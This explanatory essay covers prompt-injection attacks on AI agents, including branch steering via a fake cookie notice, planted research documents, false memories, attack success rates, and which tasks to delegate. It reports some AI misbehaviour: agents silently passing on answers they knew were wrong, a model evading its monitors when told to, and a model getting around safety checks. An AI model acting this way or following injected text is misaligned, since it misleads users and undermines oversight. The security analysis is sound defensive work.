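An agent that operates a browser can't plan a single fixed sequence of actions, because it doesn't know what each page will look like. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planning model write many alternatives in advance. For example, the program closes a cookie notice if one is visible and otherwise continues. A separate model looks at the screen and reports which case applies. These plans contain about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

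The attacker can't add a branch to the approved plan but can influence which one the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advert imitates a cookie notice. The model that processes the screenshot classifies the advert as a cookie notice, so the program clicks it and arrives at the attacker's website. Every step was in the approved plan. As a defence, they considered comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, but an attacker who writes the advert can also make its code describe a cookie notice.

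Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark for these attacks, with tasks such as bank transfers and changes to a patient's dose. It also includes attacks that change a value within the correct branch. The 74 attacks that all the systems could run succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the adapted CaMeL, so planning in advance made almost no difference. In adapting CaMeL, Foerster and colleagues had left out its rules on how data may be used, which are hard to apply to a mouse click. None of the benchmark's 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the adapted CaMeL's utility.

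COBRA achieves this partly by asking the user for missing facts. When told to send an order to the saved delivery address, it asks the user for the address instead of trusting the one on the page. But a model writes COBRA's rules, and in a check of 30 cases it wrote one set that was too strict and one that allowed an unauthorised operation. COBRA also can't verify the conditions that determine which authorised action to take. If a user authorises buying from either of two shops depending on which has stock, a false "out of stock" notice can still determine which shop gets the money, unless the planner recognises the problem and asks the user.

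### Misleading the user

Hidden text can make an agent give a false answer even if the agent uses no tools. For example, hidden text in a contract can change the notice period given in a summary. The risk is greater when an agent combines many sources, because the user is less likely to read them. *Deep research* agents split a question into several searches and write a report from the results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted documents that supported a chosen false conclusion and attributed them to institutions with different levels of authority. The agents could take in the false material at one stage and reuse it in the final report without checking it. Defences applied before and after the research made this error less common but didn't eliminate it.

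An agent may even notice the error and not tell the user. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) changed only the part of a tool's result that contained the answer. Some agents questioned the result and stated the correct value while working, then gave the user the wrong one without comment. A user who saw only the final answer would have no reason to doubt it.

### False memories

Some agents save facts for later tasks, so an injection read during one task can cause harm in another. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where hidden text names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider, and saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company. Removing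 hidden text would stop this version, but an attacker could put the same sentence in the page's visible text.

The delay can defeat limits that apply only within one session. The assistant may open no outside page on the day of the cancellation, so software that checks only that day's reading would treat the context as trusted. To prevent this, the program has to store the "untrusted" label with the memory entry and reapply it when the assistant retrieves the entry.

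In tests on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called MINJA placed false records in the agent's memory more than 95% of the time, and over 70% of attacks achieved their goal. The attacker submitted ordinary queries to the agent instead of planting text on a website, so these rates don't apply directly to the travel scenario. A later paper cited by TechRadar describes the test conditions as idealised.

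Forcepoint suggests recording where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it. The software would hold a new memory for confirmation if it contradicted an old one, and would treat memories about payments or security contacts as especially risky. The contradiction check can't catch a false memory that is the first on its subject.

### How small risks add up

An agent that reads a great deal can face a high total risk even if each document is unlikely to cause harm. If each document has a probability *p* of causing a successful attack, and the documents are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* documents is:

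1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an illustrative *p* of 0.1%, the agent avoids harm on any one document with probability 0.999. It avoids harm on all of 1,000 documents with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one successful attack is about 63%.

| Documents read | Chance of at least one success at 0.1% each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

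A rate of 0.1% is far too high for random web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found about ten known injection phrases per million URLs, and most models ignore most of those. That rate is more plausible for an inbox or bug tracker that an attacker has targeted, because they can send as many messages as they like.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the total chance of success usually grows more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with a model in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, about 25 would have made success almost certain. After 200 attempts, the measured success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, probably because attacks worked quickly on some targets and never on others.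 Because attempts aren't independent, an attack that works once may also work on every copy of the same agent.

### How well current models resist

OpenAI's own tests show a large recent improvement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a defence rate of 99.79% per query for the newer model, released in September, so 0.21% of attacks succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against the older model and about 330 against the newer one.

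Other tests give much higher rates, partly because they use different attacks and older models.

| Test | Model | Attack success | Attempts and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Average per query |
| TechRepublic, on OpenAI's August 2026 tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | Average over all attempts |
| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | Full access, no automated reviewer |
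| Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | OpenAI's automated reviewer on |
| Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026 | 19 models, many old or small | 3.2% to 41.9% | One run per case, no added defence |
| Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 | Five models | 10.7% to 29.6% | Live test accounts, no added defence |

OpenAI and a competitor both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and their results differ fivefold. Each company has a reason to prefer its own figure. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses in these tests, so GPT-6 Astra may do worse against an attacker that works differently. The chance of a breach in ordinary use also depends on how often attackers try and what the agent can do, so none of these rates measures it.

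Resistance to injection doesn't improve with every release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the next version did better, but that a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 in automated behaviour tests was accepting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. An attacker whose direct orders no longer work might still claim to be authorised.

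Failed attacks may also go unnoticed. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, no model explicitly refused an injection in more than 1% of runs. The models usually resisted by carrying on with their work, which protects the user but doesn't reveal the attack.

### The dispute over general-purpose agents

Researchers and developers disagree about whether anyone should rely on a general-purpose agent that reads untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. They expect better training and detection only to make attacks harder. They compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from fooling a model. They therefore recommend agents that can do only certain kinds of task.

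Meta's Rule of Two is less restrictive. It lets an agent combine all three risky properties under supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta still prefers human approval and conventional software limits, but it is also researching AI models that could supervise agents.

Companies that sell general-purpose agents rely more on training, monitoring and confirmations. Their best argument is that people want agents for tasks nobody has planned in detail, which strict designs often fail at. In Choi and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's strict mode completed 36.5% of tasks, compared with 86.5% for the ordinary agent. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 completed 184 of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent and 140 under COBRA. A company that accepted this many more failed tasks to prevent a rare attack could lose more than the attack would have cost.

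They can also point to the fall in OpenAI's measured rate from 3.77% to 0.21% within about a month. That fall is too large to dismiss, even if the tests favour OpenAI's training, but the test concerns malicious instructions. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 already resisted these almost perfectly, yet forged data still misled it about half the time. Until someone repeats that experiment on newer models, the progress against instructions is weak evidence of resistance to false facts.

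Monitoring can catch problems that training misses, and it lets a developer stop an attack that has started to work. OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for signs of misbehavior, but an agent that is fooled by a false invoice may show no such signs. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to, though it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions overall. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found the model getting around safety checks to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This is evidence that monitoring is useful, and a reason to enforce limits where the model can't change them.

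Confirmations are the weakest of the three. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a forged source can make such a command look reasonable. Meta's rule has the same problem because it relies on a person's approval when an agent has all three properties.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want to know what an attacker can never achieve, which can't be established from a low average attack success rate. Developers want to know whether an agent does more good than harm, and a low rate matters a great deal for that. On guarantees, the evidence supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Their designs don't prevent lies either, but they restrict what a lie can lead to. Whether a general-purpose agent is good enough without a guarantee depends on the task.

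### Deciding which tasks are acceptable

The expected loss from a task is the number of documents multiplied by the chance of a successful attack per document and the loss from each successful attack. If that chance is 0.1%, an agent that pays 1,000 invoices with a £50 cap on each payment has an expected loss of at most £50. Raising the cap to £20,000 raises that maximum to £20,000, even though the agent is no easier to fool.

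Losses could be much higher than this average, because one successful method may work on every invoice. A £50 cap would then allow losses of up to £50,000 before anyone noticed. The software should therefore also stop the agent once its payments reach a daily or weekly limit.

OpenAI's guide for companies advises them to ask which results would be irreversible and which would be hard to detect. A company can often restore a changed file if it has a copy, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history to a stranger. Harm that goes undetected can continue, and no one will know to reverse it.

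| Task | Likely worst loss | Can someone undo it? | When would someone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling bug reports | A maintainer's time | Yes | On opening the report |
| Paying known suppliers small amounts | The total spending cap | Sometimes | When checking the accounts |
| Rejecting job applicants | An honest applicant's chance of the job | Rarely | Possibly never |
| Emailing customer records to outsiders | Every record the agent can read | No | Perhaps only after misuse |

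An agent that can be fooled can still reasonably label bug reports without supervision, provided the label doesn't start another agent with greater powers. It can also pay small invoices if the company sets a total cap and checks the accounts often enough to recover any money paid wrongly.

Letting an agent reject job applicants is risky, even if its only tool looks harmless. A false CV can push an honest applicant off the shortlist, and that person may never learn why. The employer could let the agent organise the applications but have a person verify the deciding qualifications and make the rejections. An agent that handles customer records shouldn't be able to send them to an outsider unless someone who can see both the records and the recipient has approved that particular message, because checking afterwards is too late.
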